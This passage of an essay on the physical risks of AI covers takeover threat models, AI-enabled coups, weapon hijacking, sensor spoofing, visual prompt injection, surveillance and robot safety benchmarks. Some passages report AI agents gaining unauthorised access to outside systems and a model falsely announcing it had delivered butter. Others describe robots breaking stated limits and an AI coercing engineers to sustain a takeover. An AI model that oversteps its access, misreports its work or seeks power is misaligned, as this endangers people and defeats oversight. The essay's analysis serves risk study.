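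Lee's other reason is that AI depends on human labour. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and Lee, discusses the work AI systems would have to take over to become self-sufficient. They would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, etch the silicon into chips, keep the power plants running and repair whatever broke. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of technicians know things nobody has written down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from malfunctioning.

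Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* notes that factories can't make more of an advanced product without making more of every component in it, and that any work people have to do is slow. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, spent years and $20 million just on a plan for its next collider.

Lee also doubts that ordinary automation will remove the need for people. In most workplaces, a robot bolted to the floor is cheaper and sturdier than one that walks, and it can do perhaps 95% to 99% of a job if someone brings it parts and repairs it. The remaining work is scattered across places like mines, crawl spaces and telephone poles. If a factory needs ore from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't. Even a highly automated economy therefore needs a lot of people.

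Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, reach a related conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, and argue that policy should focus on limiting power. A company or government would normally want a system to perform well on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. Lee mainly predicts that the physical world will hold AI back, while Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that people keep some of those limits in place. The difference matters because a government that gives AI control of its weapons removes a limit that would otherwise have lasted for years, while AI still lacked the factories and repairs it needed.

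Cotra's best reply is that dependence on people doesn't make an AI system safe. Rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers, and many ruled for decades. An AI that needed engineers could threaten them, pay them or persuade them that it was running things well. Lee's argument therefore gives strong reason to doubt sudden extinction, but weaker reason to doubt a lasting takeover. It gives little reason to doubt a single disaster, since an AI system could do a week of damage without a working chip factory.

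The dependence may also be temporary. Cotra expects companies to train models on the unwritten knowledge of chip technicians because automating those jobs would be profitable, and she thinks future models will be better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening, with a median estimate of fifty years.

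Much of the gap comes from what they think is wrong with today's humanoid robots. Cotra thinks the main problem is their software, which developers are improving quickly. Since factories already make thousands of robots a year, she thinks better software could turn them into a useful workforce. Lee sees problems with their hardware too. Their hands are clumsy, their batteries run down, and a motor that wears out after a week makes a robot useless to most employers. He bases this partly on Starship, a company whose four-mile-an-hour delivery robots seemed to work well when he saw them at a university six years ago. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

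Neither Cotra nor Lee knows how many people AI needs now. Cotra guesses tens of millions and would like someone to map the whole production chain, count the people in it and track the number. She wonders whether a thousand unskilled workers, wearing head cameras and taking instructions through earpieces, might eventually be enough alongside millions of robots. Lee agrees that AI could direct people this way a decade or more before robots could replace them, but he thinks it would need tens of millions and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. The number affects the danger as well as the forecast, because an AI that needed fifty million people could face a mass strike, while one that needed a thousand might find enough willing defectors or people it could coerce.

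### When machines replace the people

On this view, robots and autonomous weapons are dangerous because they would end AI's dependence on people. Weapons could stop people from entering a data centre to switch an AI off, and could threaten the engineers who keep the power on. But a drone can't mend a power line, so an AI with only weapons would still need those engineers and would be vulnerable to sabotage, as any regime that uses forced labour is. Robots would make the engineers unnecessary. An AI with both would have little reason to keep people alive unless its aims included them.

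In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path to this point into three thresholds. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can keep it going without people, however badly. It reaches "parity" when losing the machines would slow it down more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when people only get in the way, as in chess, where a human partner can no longer help the best programs. She applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which includes the chip factories and power plants. AI would become self-sufficient at roughly the point where production reached adequacy. She expects that by the time production reached supremacy, every country would rely on a fully automated military, and taking over the world would be "trivial" for AI systems that tried.

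Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, expects a superintelligence to create a robot economy within months. In an interview that Luisa Rodriguez summarised, he accepts that its inability to affect the physical world directly would hold it back at first, but he expects it to put its effort into robotics. Car factories already work with similar components, so their owners could convert them to make robots, much as manufacturers switched to military goods in wartime. Until the robots are built, unskilled workers coached by AI might do the physical work.

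The wartime comparison supports the claim that factories can change products quickly. It supports Kokotajlo's timescale less well, because those factories had experienced workers and made things that engineers already knew how to build. The first million robots of a new design would also reveal faults that no one had found in the first hundred. A timescale of months seems too short unless AI systems first become very good at predicting such faults, which Lee doubts will happen.

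Critics can also answer that an AI might find another route to physical power, which would make limits on robots a poor safeguard. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence might learn to design living things that work as tiny factories, and their "best wild guess" is that it would need less than a week to understand DNA well enough. Cotra does not rule out microscopic machines that copy themselves. If either happened, limits on robots and weapons would come too late. But no one has shown that intelligence alone can shorten biological research this much, and Lee's point about experiments applies especially to organisms that nobody has ever grown.

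Governments and companies have more control over the ordinary route. Cotra notes that an AI might be able to run a power plant and still depend on people because the owners had never let it do so. She expects AI companies to automate their own supply chains as soon as they can. If she is right, the dependence that Lee relies on will last only as long as it is cheaper than automation, unless a government decides to keep some human jobs for safety.

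### Coups with obedient machines

The coup argument instead assumes that the AI does exactly what its owner wants, and that the owner wants to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group seize power because the group would no longer need many other people to cooperate.

Coups have sometimes failed because the plotters couldn't get that cooperation. In August 1991, the men who tried to take power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha Group to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. When General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the army replaced him and other units opened fire. A single refusal rarely decides the outcome, but plotters can't know beforehand how many people will refuse.

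Obedience would be easier to predict from machines than from soldiers. Soldiers each decide whether to follow an order, but drones with the same software and instructions will probably all obey or all refuse. A head of government with authority over the armed forces' AI could openly order it to put loyalty to him above the law. Someone involved in training the model could give it a secret loyalty that testers might miss. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a third possibility, in which a small group keeps the most capable models to itself and uses them to plan and carry out a seizure of power.

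Drones and robots might help a coup succeed even if they are a long way from replacing an army. They can destroy a vehicle, but they are poor at searching a building or keeping a crowd away from a television station. Some coups, however, have succeeded with a few units while the rest of the armed forces waited to see who would win, and a large drone fleet might persuade them to wait.

Anthropic has proposed contract terms that would keep a person in the kill chain. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026) describes them as partly addressing the danger to democracy. A human in the loop is only a partial remedy because how many people are involved matters as much as whether anyone is. A handful of hurried officers could approve every strike by a large drone fleet, and it is much easier to find a handful who will go along with a coup than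 a loyal regiment.

Engineers could instead build AI systems that refuse unlawful orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models not to help with coups and auditors to look for secret loyalties. In principle, such a machine could be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But during a coup, both sides usually claim to be the lawful government, and the machine would have to decide between them. Commanders would also dislike a weapon that might refuse an order in battle. A machine that can reject its commander's orders might also do so for bad reasons, which brings back the original worry about losing control.

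The two dangers can also occur together. A comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who attempts such a coup would make it easy for AI systems with aims of their own to take power instead. The plotter would have to trust the AI systems to carry out the takeover, and he couldn't easily use other people to keep them in check, because those might be the people he was trying to overthrow. Once he had removed every official who could stop him, there might be no one left to stop the AI systems.

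### Remotely controlled weapons

A Substack essay, *If you are worried about dangerous AI ...*, argues that remotely operated weapons can be hijacked even if a person chooses every target. It imagines an AI system that is better than most people at nearly everything they do on a computer, including hacking. Such a system could take over a remotely controlled drone as easily as an autonomous one, by seizing the link used to control it. If the weapon could be fired only by people physically present, the AI would have to persuade them, and a pilot would probably refuse to bomb her own parliament however convincing the order looked.

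In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained unauthorised access to the real computer systems of outside organisations, as both companies acknowledged. These incidents are evidence that agents can get past boundaries their operators believed were secure. They involved no physical harm, and they are not evidence that agents could take over a weapon, which may be much better protected.

The essay goes too far in treating the two kinds of weapon as equally exposed. An ordinary remotely piloted drone needs its link throughout the mission, so its owners may be able to stop it by shutting down the transmitter or jamming the signal once they realise it has been stolen. This won't work against a drone that can finish its attack alone. But an intruder can't take over an autonomous drone in flight if it receives no signals, although someone could have tampered with its software before launch.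 To take over a drone controlled through an optical fibre, an intruder would probably have to get into the pilot's equipment. A weapon's exposure depends on how commands and software updates reach it, so the official categories, which are based on who selects the target, are a poor guide.

In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that AI will cause human extinction. But he takes the catastrophic risks of AI and robotics seriously, because such systems affect the world physically and are open to "class breaks", in which one flaw lets an attacker into every system of the same type. Someone who finds a flaw in a drone's control software, for example, might gain access to the whole fleet. Deploying many copies of the same system is therefore risky even if the system never makes a mistake of its own.

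The essay favors an international treaty banning both autonomous and remotely controlled weapons. It predicts that armed forces will reply that their systems can't be hacked and that their enemies wouldn't give up such weapons. Experience with other computer systems is a good reason to doubt the first reply. The second is a version of the race argument, which is hard to dismiss for a country like Ukraine.

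The essay's fallback proposals are more realistic. It suggests keeping fewer remotely controlled weapons, overseeing their purchase more closely and making the most destructive ones the hardest to operate remotely. It says nuclear weapons should never be remotely controlled. It also proposes that people arm weapons by hand. An intruder who took over the network would then get only the drones that crews had already armed. This would take more time and labour. If arming a drone took one minute, a single technician would need more than eight hours to arm 500.

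## What do sensors add to the risk?

Even an unarmed drone's camera can show an AI system, and whoever runs it, where people are and what they are doing at that moment. The camera can't hurt anyone directly, but much of what can go wrong with this information can happen even if the system controls no motor or weapon.

A language model without sensors has only its training data, which stops at some date, and whatever people type. The training data may cover how ammunition depots arrange their gates, but not that the north gate of this depot is open now. A live camera shows that the gate is open, updates many times a second, and also shows who walked through and with whom. Nobody has to notice the gate and report it, which saves time and is often why the camera was installed. But this also removes a person who might have added something useful, for example that the gate is open because surveyors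 are at work.

### When the picture is wrong

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, treats perception as the innermost layer of a robot, on which its reasoning, planning and movement all depend. Errors in perception tend to grow as they pass to the outer layers. If the vision software misses a pedestrian, the planning software receives data showing an empty road and may not brake.

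Such errors are most likely when conditions differ from those in training. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models on simulated tasks, such as picking up a tin of soup, and changed one condition at a time. Success rates fell from 95% to below 30% after modest changes to the camera's position or the arm's starting pose. UniVLA's rate fell from 95% to 4% when the camera moved. Most of the models performed much better with a new background, and extra objects on the table made little difference to several. But performance fell sharply when the researchers moved the object the arm was supposed to pick up, which suggests that the models had memorised its usual position.

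Developers are fixing some of this, though *AnyCamVLA* (2026) still describes sensitivity to camera position as a critical barrier to using these models outside controlled settings. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) traces the loss of performance mainly to the part of a model that works out where things are, and argues that correcting this part shows existing models to be more robust than they look. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) trains a model to produce the same movement from different views of the same scene. The improvement carried over to real robots and to camera positions not covered in training.

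*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) describes a robot working from a hand-held camera. The robot's remaining failures came mainly from objects at the edge of the picture, movements beyond the arm's reach and the robot blocking its own view. Training alone may not fix a blocked view, because the picture doesn't contain the information the robot needs. The robot needs a second camera to see from another angle, or a rule that it stops when it can't see.

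People can also deceive sensors. Li and colleagues describe small changes to a visual input that could make a driverless car misread a stop sign, as well as attacks that feed a sensor a false signal (spoofing) or drown out the true one (jamming). Unlike fog, an enemy can search for a model's weak points, so the model's error rate in ordinary tests is a poor guide to how it will perform under attack.

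A model may also treat something in the scene as an instruction, because it receives the picture and its owner's command in one input, without a firm boundary between what to look at and what to obey. Perlo and colleagues warn that defences which check only images or only words may miss an attack that combines them. Ignoring all text in the scene would not work either, since a delivery robot should obey a sign that closes the pavement. A short list of permitted movements, enforced by conventional software, is more dependable because it limits what a false instruction can make the robot do.

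### One threat in 10,000

A detector can mislead its users even when nobody deceives it and it performs exactly as its maker promised. Suppose it catches 99% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, and one case in 10,000 is a threat. A million cases would then produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
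| All cases | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are real. Any given alarm is therefore almost certainly false, but a guard who hears that the detector is "99% accurate" may assume the opposite.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*), where *p* is the share of cases that are threats, *d* is the share of threats that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless cases that it flags. When threats are rare, catching more of them hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. Even if this detector caught all 100 threats, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. To make half of them real, its makers would have to cut false alarms a hundredfold, to about one harmless case in 10,000. Missile-warning systems, such as the Soviet one that gave a false alarm in 1983, face an extreme version of this problem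 because real attacks are very rare.

Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, have had results of this kind. Their gun-detection software, Omnilert, searches images from 9,500 cameras. It has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to a state inspector general's report that The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, described. (The other 99% were not necessarily mistakes by the software, because some may have been toy guns.)

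On 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps outside Kenwood High School. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and thought it showed a gun. According to a timeline from Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert came at 7:04 p.m. and safety staff cancelled it within two minutes. The principal missed the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer at 7:17, and the first police arrived at 7:23. Allen told The Banner that they pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and found the crisp packet. The company blamed the false alert on the lighting, the colours of the packet and the way he held it, while the inspector general blamed the position and angle of his hand.

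Omnilert was on the lowest rung of the ladder of reach, yet a boy ended up at gunpoint. The safety staff checked the image and got it right, but their answer didn't reach the principal, so a lack of human checking wasn't the main problem. The inspector general found that someone who zoomed in on the picture on a phone could miss the cancellation message. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends alerts only to its security team, whose head says it has had no false positives.

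Face recognition in London shows that a detector can do far better than the one in the table. Police cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist, and an officer reviews each match. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that between September 2024 and September 2025 the system scanned more than three million faces, produced ten false alerts and led to 962 arrests. That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces and one arrest for every 3,100. South West Londoner reports that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. Such alarms therefore need not be mostly false, though these figures don't show how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

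Even so, a low error rate doesn't guarantee useful alerts. British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces at London railway stations between February and July 2026 and got one alert, which was false. The trial cost more than £320,000, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. Police in Western Australia, who also used an NEC algorithm, got 209 alerts from more than 900,000 faces and made 79 arrests in three months. The list of wanted people and the location of the cameras may matter as much as the algorithm.

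Errors may also affect some groups more than others. Eight of the ten people whom the London system wrongly flagged were black, though the force told the BBC that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The likelihood of such an imbalance arising by chance depends on how many of the people scanned were black. If half were, a system that treated everyone alike would have at least eight black people among ten wrongly flagged about one time in eighteen. If a fifth were, this would happen less than one time in 10,000.

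### Surveillance without an analyst for each camera

Accuracy also makes mass surveillance a greater danger. Governments have long been able to install more cameras than they could watch. Fraser Sampson, the former UK surveillance camera commissioner, says in *Can police facial recognition regulation bring meaningful reform to biometric surveillance?* that London Underground has around 70,000 public-facing cameras. If one person can watch ten screens, watching every camera around the clock would take 21,000 eight-hour shifts a day. No police force would pay for that, so somebody had to decide whom to watch. Software that searches every feed removes most of the labour, and police no longer have to choose whom to watch.

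Combining camera feeds reveals information that no single camera shows. One camera may show a woman entering a clinic, another her front door and a third a trade-union meeting. In the past, an analyst had to suspect her before connecting these sightings, but software can connect them for everyone and let its owner look for suspects afterwards. Military systems such as Maven already put many feeds on one map. Anthropic has sought contract limits on using its models for mass surveillance.

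Perlo and colleagues point out that robots would extend surveillance to places without fixed cameras, including the home. They warn that people inside a government or company could use private data streams to follow someone's movements day and night and suppress dissent. Such data could also add to the risk of a coup, because plotters could use it to identify the officers most likely to refuse their orders and remove them first.

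Sampson thinks public debate focuses too much on live face recognition and too little on ordinary cameras. Live recognition checks people against a list and keeps almost nothing about those who don't match, whereas ordinary cameras keep everything, and AI tools can search it later. He compares live recognition to spear fishing and stored footage to trawling. An audit of the Metropolitan Police by the UK's data protection regulator supports his view. All three of its "urgent" recommendations were about searches of stored images, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The audit still rated the force's controls on both kinds of search as "reasonable" overall.

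Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil-liberties group, also objects to the live cameras. It calls the scanning of more than three million people in a year alarming and any further expansion disproportionate, and it notes that most of those flagged were not wanted for arrest. Its objection would apply even if the system never made a mistake. The police reply that they immediately delete the data of anyone not on the list, and the Metropolitan Police announced that a court had ruled their use of the cameras lawful. Deletion protects people, but it depends on a rule that a later government could change while keeping the same cameras. The force also plans to add fixed face-recognition cameras in the West End by the end of 2026, and its commissioner wants more AI analysis of ordinary footage, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

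### When a system changes what it sees

Suppose a security robot detects a man near a fence and drives towards him. He backs away quickly. The robot's model labels this as flight and raises its estimate of the threat, so the robot speeds up and the man runs. Each new image seems to confirm the mistaken judgement that he is a threat, although the robot caused the behaviour it is reacting to.

Most feedback loops exist to correct errors. A robot that sees its hand two centimetres too far left, for example, can move it right. But a loop can also make an error grow. Each round multiplies the error by a factor engineers call the loop's gain, *g*, so an initial error *x* becomes *x* × *gⁿ* after *n* rounds. An error of 10 centimetres shrinks to about 3 millimetres in five rounds if the gain is 0.5, but grows to about 62 centimetres in ten rounds if the gain is 1.2, perhaps before anyone can stop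 the robot.

Engineers can estimate the gain of a thermostat or an autopilot before they switch it on because they have equations for each part, but nobody has such equations for a large neural network. The control-engineering argument therefore holds that developers should not keep adding sensors and actuators to systems whose workings they don't understand, especially while they are still changing the software. Each addition creates new ways for one fault to set off another, and testing can't cover them all. Ten sensors that each distinguish only ten readings can produce ten billion combinations, which would take more than 300 years to check at one per second.

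The argument also applies to training. A model that learns from rich contact with the world may acquire habits that look right in every test and cause trouble only under a rare combination of events. In a harmless example, the simulated arms reached for the place where an object used to be, a habit that was invisible until someone moved the object.

One objection to withholding sensors is that a model too dangerous to connect is already dangerous, because somebody can connect it later. Withholding them would then be a fragile safeguard that distracts from the model itself. Proponents of withholding them can answer that a model learns to act in many different places partly by practicing with live sensors and motors. If so, withholding these during training prevents a danger that disconnecting the finished model would only postpone. But the argument doesn't rule out every connection. Engineers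 have always worked with parts they can't write equations for, including human drivers, by limiting what those parts can do.

### When a sensor prevents harm

If a machine is going to move anyway, removing its sensors only makes it unable to see what is around it. Fei and colleagues found that when a robot's main camera moved, a model with a second camera on the robot's wrist still succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for a version without it. When the researchers blacked out the main view, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in between 43% and 67% of attempts. Even surveillance cameras can protect people. Face recognition helped police find a missing child at a Manchester carnival in August 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK police widen live facial recognition deployments despite opposition* (2026).

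The detector in the table, whose alarms were 99% false, could be an excellent safety device. Suppose it watches the path of a warehouse robot that makes 10,000 moves a day, with a person in the way of one of them. The detector will almost certainly stop the robot for that person, and will also stop it needlessly about 100 times. If each stop lasts ten seconds, the warehouse loses 17 minutes a day, which is a small loss compared with a crushed leg. If the same detector fired a gun, it would shoot about 100 harmless people for each real threat. The control-engineering argument has little force against the warehouse detector, because its signal can cut the motor's power through a simple circuit that bypasses the AI model and that engineers can test thoroughly.

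This works when stopping is safe and the robot treats a dirty or dead sensor as if someone were in the way. A second sensor also helps. If each sensor misses one person in 100 and their failures are independent, together they will miss only one in 10,000. However, two cameras in the same fog do not fail independently.

With weapons, whether sensors raise or lower the risk depends on what decisions people may use the readings to justify. A live picture just before a strike can show a family who entered the building after the planner chose it, so the commander can call the strike off. But a drone can't see people hidden by a roof, and a commander who treats "no civilians detected" as permission may strike a building she would otherwise have left alone.

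Sensors that detect faults can reduce risk. For example, one that picks up unusual vibration can shut down a robot arm before a worn bearing fails and the arm drops its load. Letting a model adjust the arm in response to the vibration is riskier, because every adjustment changes the readings the model receives next.

A camera that keeps a warehouse robot from hitting people also records them all day, and its owner may later use the recordings for other purposes. If the sensor is needed only to stop the robot, a laser scanner that measures distance is often enough, and it cannot recognise anyone.

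## How reliably do current models control robots?

In tests from 2026, general AI models connected to an unfamiliar robot, wrote software for it in minutes, and steered it through simple tasks. They also got lost in an office corridor, and one flew a drone into a wall. Tests like these measure how often a robot finishes a job, so they provide little evidence about how often it would hurt somebody. There is hardly any data on that for general-purpose robots.

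### Passing the butter

Many of the newest robots divide the work between two models. A language model decides what to do next, such as fetching the butter, and a vision-language-action model turns the decision into movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, tested only the language model, using a robot simple enough to need no vision-language-action model. The robot has wheels, a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, and conventional software maps its surroundings and steers it around obstacles. The language model chose from a list of commands, such as driving forward, taking a photo, going to a point on the map or sending someone a message.

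Six models attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people also operated the robot, using the same commands through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the building's layout beforehand.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages by the door | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the customer has moved, and ask where | 0% | 0% | 100% |
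| Wait until the customer has taken the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Do a whole delivery in 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, succeeding in 12 of its 30 runs (40%), while people averaged 95%. That gap is far too large to be luck. The ranking of the models means little, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in 11 runs, only one fewer than Gemini. All six models date from 2025, so the 40% figure may be too low for today's models.

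The models' failures are more informative than their scores. xAI's Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and set off for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have picked it up. Sharrock and colleagues attribute Claude's 60% for route planning to luck. The models kept choosing points in a straight line through walls, and after enough failed attempts the robot had drifted around the corner, near the kitchen.

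A low score doesn't always mean a dangerous robot. In one run, Claude correctly identified the likely bag, turned for a better look, lost track of where it was and gave up. That counted as a failure, though most people would rather have a robot that stops when it is confused than one that guesses. In a more worrying incident, a model trying to warn people about a staircase drove closer to photograph it and went over the edge. Once the researchers told the AI that its robot had wheels, it began avoiding stairs, but they point out that nobody could list every such fact about a more complicated machine.

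Gemini ER 1.5, a model Google trained to reason about robots, scored only 27%. This is only weak evidence against such training, because the model responds about as fast as Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash and may be built on it.

### A robot dog and a drone

In August 2025, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) divided eight of the company's staff, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. That team completed seven of the eight tasks, while the other completed six, and it took about half as long on the tasks both finished. Neither team got its robot to fetch the ball autonomously. The experiment involved only two teams on a single day, so it can't show how much Claude would help people in general.

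Even with Claude's help, one team caused the most dangerous moment. They told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, overlooking that the other team was sitting at a table less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off.

In *Project Fetch: Phase two*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher only plugged in the laptop, typed the first instruction and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, such as connecting to the robot's camera, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds on average. The team with Claude had needed 181 minutes and the team without it 361. Less than a year earlier, Opus 4.1 could not get past connecting to the robot.

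The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it should, since a roboticist would have been much quicker than either team. It also measures only programming speed. When Opus 4.7 had to push the ball home, it got the robot into position behind the ball but couldn't control the push. People using a handheld controller could do this after some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and correcting the next nudge.

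Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, found that a model's success depends heavily on how it is connected to the machine. They tried several companies' models on several robots, mostly in simulation. When models directed each movement of a robot arm themselves, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. No model got a humanoid robot up from the floor. Keeping a legged robot upright takes roughly 83 commands a second, and today's models produce one every few seconds. The researchers paused the simulation while the model worked out its next command, so a real robot would have done worse.

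Models did much better when a controller already trained for the robot handled the movements. Even so, supervision by a language model lowered the success rate on 40 tasks the controller had already learned, because the supervisor kept overriding good movements. On three new tasks the controller failed at, one model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a significant share. A designer might therefore let the language model step in only when the controller is having trouble, if the robot can detect when that is happening.

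Small aids also made a large difference. On ten of the arm tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded 6% of the time with ordinary camera images and 32% of the time with a cursor that it could place on any spot to learn what was there and how far away it was. This is a small example of embodiment gain, and it means that if a company adds a cursor after the safety tests, the system is no longer the one it tested.

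While controlling the real robot dog, one model identified a small bin ahead but wrongly placed it safely to the left. The robot walked into the bin and dragged it along with one leg. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door until someone stopped it. Berman and colleagues also asked models to take the robot once round the office corridors using only its camera, and every model failed.

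Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* moved on to drones. Its task was to find a particular person in an office and follow them, which is closer to police or military work. Andon Labs split the task into five parts, including mapping the building, finding the way between rooms and recognising the person from a photograph. Its engineers wrote a reference solution for each part with help from coding models, then tested 15 AI models in simulation, ten times each.

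Claude Fable 5 did best. Its best runs matched or beat the reference on four of the five parts, but its average did so on only three. According to Anthropic and Andon Labs, models' consistent performance trails their best performance by about six months. Company demonstration videos usually show good runs, but the safety of someone near the drone depends on the bad ones. On a real drone, Fable 5 followed a person more closely than the reference program did, but it also flew into a wall that its faulty map showed as a doorway. The tests used slow drones in a single office, so they don't show how the models would perform outdoors or in a crowd.

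Models trained specifically for robots can do things that the general models in these tests could not. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid robot that, when asked, walks to a table, picks up a watering can and puts it on a low shelf. Parada works for Google DeepMind, the Google AI laboratory that made the model. Parada acknowledges that the robots are still slow but doesn't report how often they fail, so the announcement is evidence of what such a robot can do when it succeeds.

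### Knowing what is dangerous

A robot that moves perfectly can still hand a child a hot cup of coffee. Preventing this kind of mistake is called semantic safety. Google DeepMind's tests of it are named after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer who invented laws for robots. For decades, roboticists had no way to program laws written in English, but language models can at least read them. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) gave models written rules, or "constitutions", and found that the models' judgements improved. However, safeguards that developers trained for text have already failed on commercial robots.

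In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark, based largely on reports from American hospital emergency departments. One item describes a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The model has to choose the most likely injury from a list, rate how serious it would be and predict whether a proposed action would help.

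The three leading models of September 2025 identified the right danger in 92% of the written cases. They did worse at the two things a robot would need most, judging actions and understanding video. The best model correctly judged how an action would affect the risk 74% of the time. Accuracy was 27% lower on video than on text for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% lower for GPT-5, though Gemini 2.5 Pro lost much less. In another test, the model had to pick the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an accident, and Gemini came within half a second in 56% of the videos.

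Another part of the test gives the model a picture and a description of its robot's limits, such as being unable to lift more than 20 kilograms, and asks it to point to objects the robot could safely handle. Models broke the limits in between 39% and 75% of cases. A robot in an ordinary kitchen would probably do better, because the researchers designed the pictures to be difficult and kept only those in which people could see at least one forbidden object. Jindal and colleagues also found that training on just 200 more examples gave one of Google's robot models the lowest violation rate of all. But those examples were made the same way as the test, so the model may have improved more on the test than it would in real kitchens.

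Smaller, faster models generally scored lower, which is a problem because robots need quick answers and often can't wait for a data centre to respond. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) presents the company's latest model for robot planning, which is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its line of faster models. Parada calls it the company's safest robotics model in respecting limits and noticing nearby people. The announcement gives no scores, but it introduces ASIMOV-Agentic, a test of whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for human help when it is unsure. The butter robots failed to ask for such help when their customer had moved.

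In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024), Andrew Hundt and his co-authors asked language models to make choices for robots, such as how close to come to someone, whom to rescue and how to help at home. The models labelled people described as "gypsy" or "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "European" or "able-bodied". They also accepted some violent or unlawful instructions, including taking away a person's mobility aid. The models answered in text and no robot acted on their answers, and newer models may refuse more of these requests. But the study tested for unfair treatment, which injury reports leave out because it can happen without physical injury.

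### Safeguards that do not rely on the model

An older approach is to limit the damage a robot can do, whatever its model commands. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, traces this approach through the technical standards for industrial robots. The standards first covered the prevention of machine faults. When robots started working beside people, the standards added tables of how much force and pressure the human body can take. Manufacturers can then choose motors and padding that keep a robot below those limits. Speed matters more than weight because the energy of a moving arm is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed, so halving the speed removes three-quarters of the energy.

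A separate safety controller adds a second barrier. It is a small computer with its own sensor and, like the warehouse detector, it can cut the power without any input from the AI model. An engineer can set it up without understanding the model, but needs to know how far the robot travels before it stops. That distance is *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the robot's speed, *t* is the controller's reaction time and *a* is how hard the robot brakes. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 1 metre per second stops within 45 centimetres. At 2 metres per second it needs 1.4 metres. The controller must trigger the stop while a person is still further away than the stopping distance, with extra room because the person may be walking towards the robot.

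A person can do the same thing with the emergency stop button, but only if they are close enough to reach it and notice the danger in time, as the people around the robot dogs did.

Modern robots combine these barriers with the model's judgement. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report on an earlier Google DeepMind model, describes several layers of safety, from reasoning about safety before acting to separate systems that avoid collisions. The company's latest model can also stop a robot when someone comes too close. This is a useful extra layer, but it can't replace a separate controller, because the model won't stop the robot if it fails to detect the person.

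Mechanical safeguards work best against collisions and do little about several other ways in which a household robot could cause harm:

| What goes wrong | Limits on speed and force | Separate stop |
|---|---|---|
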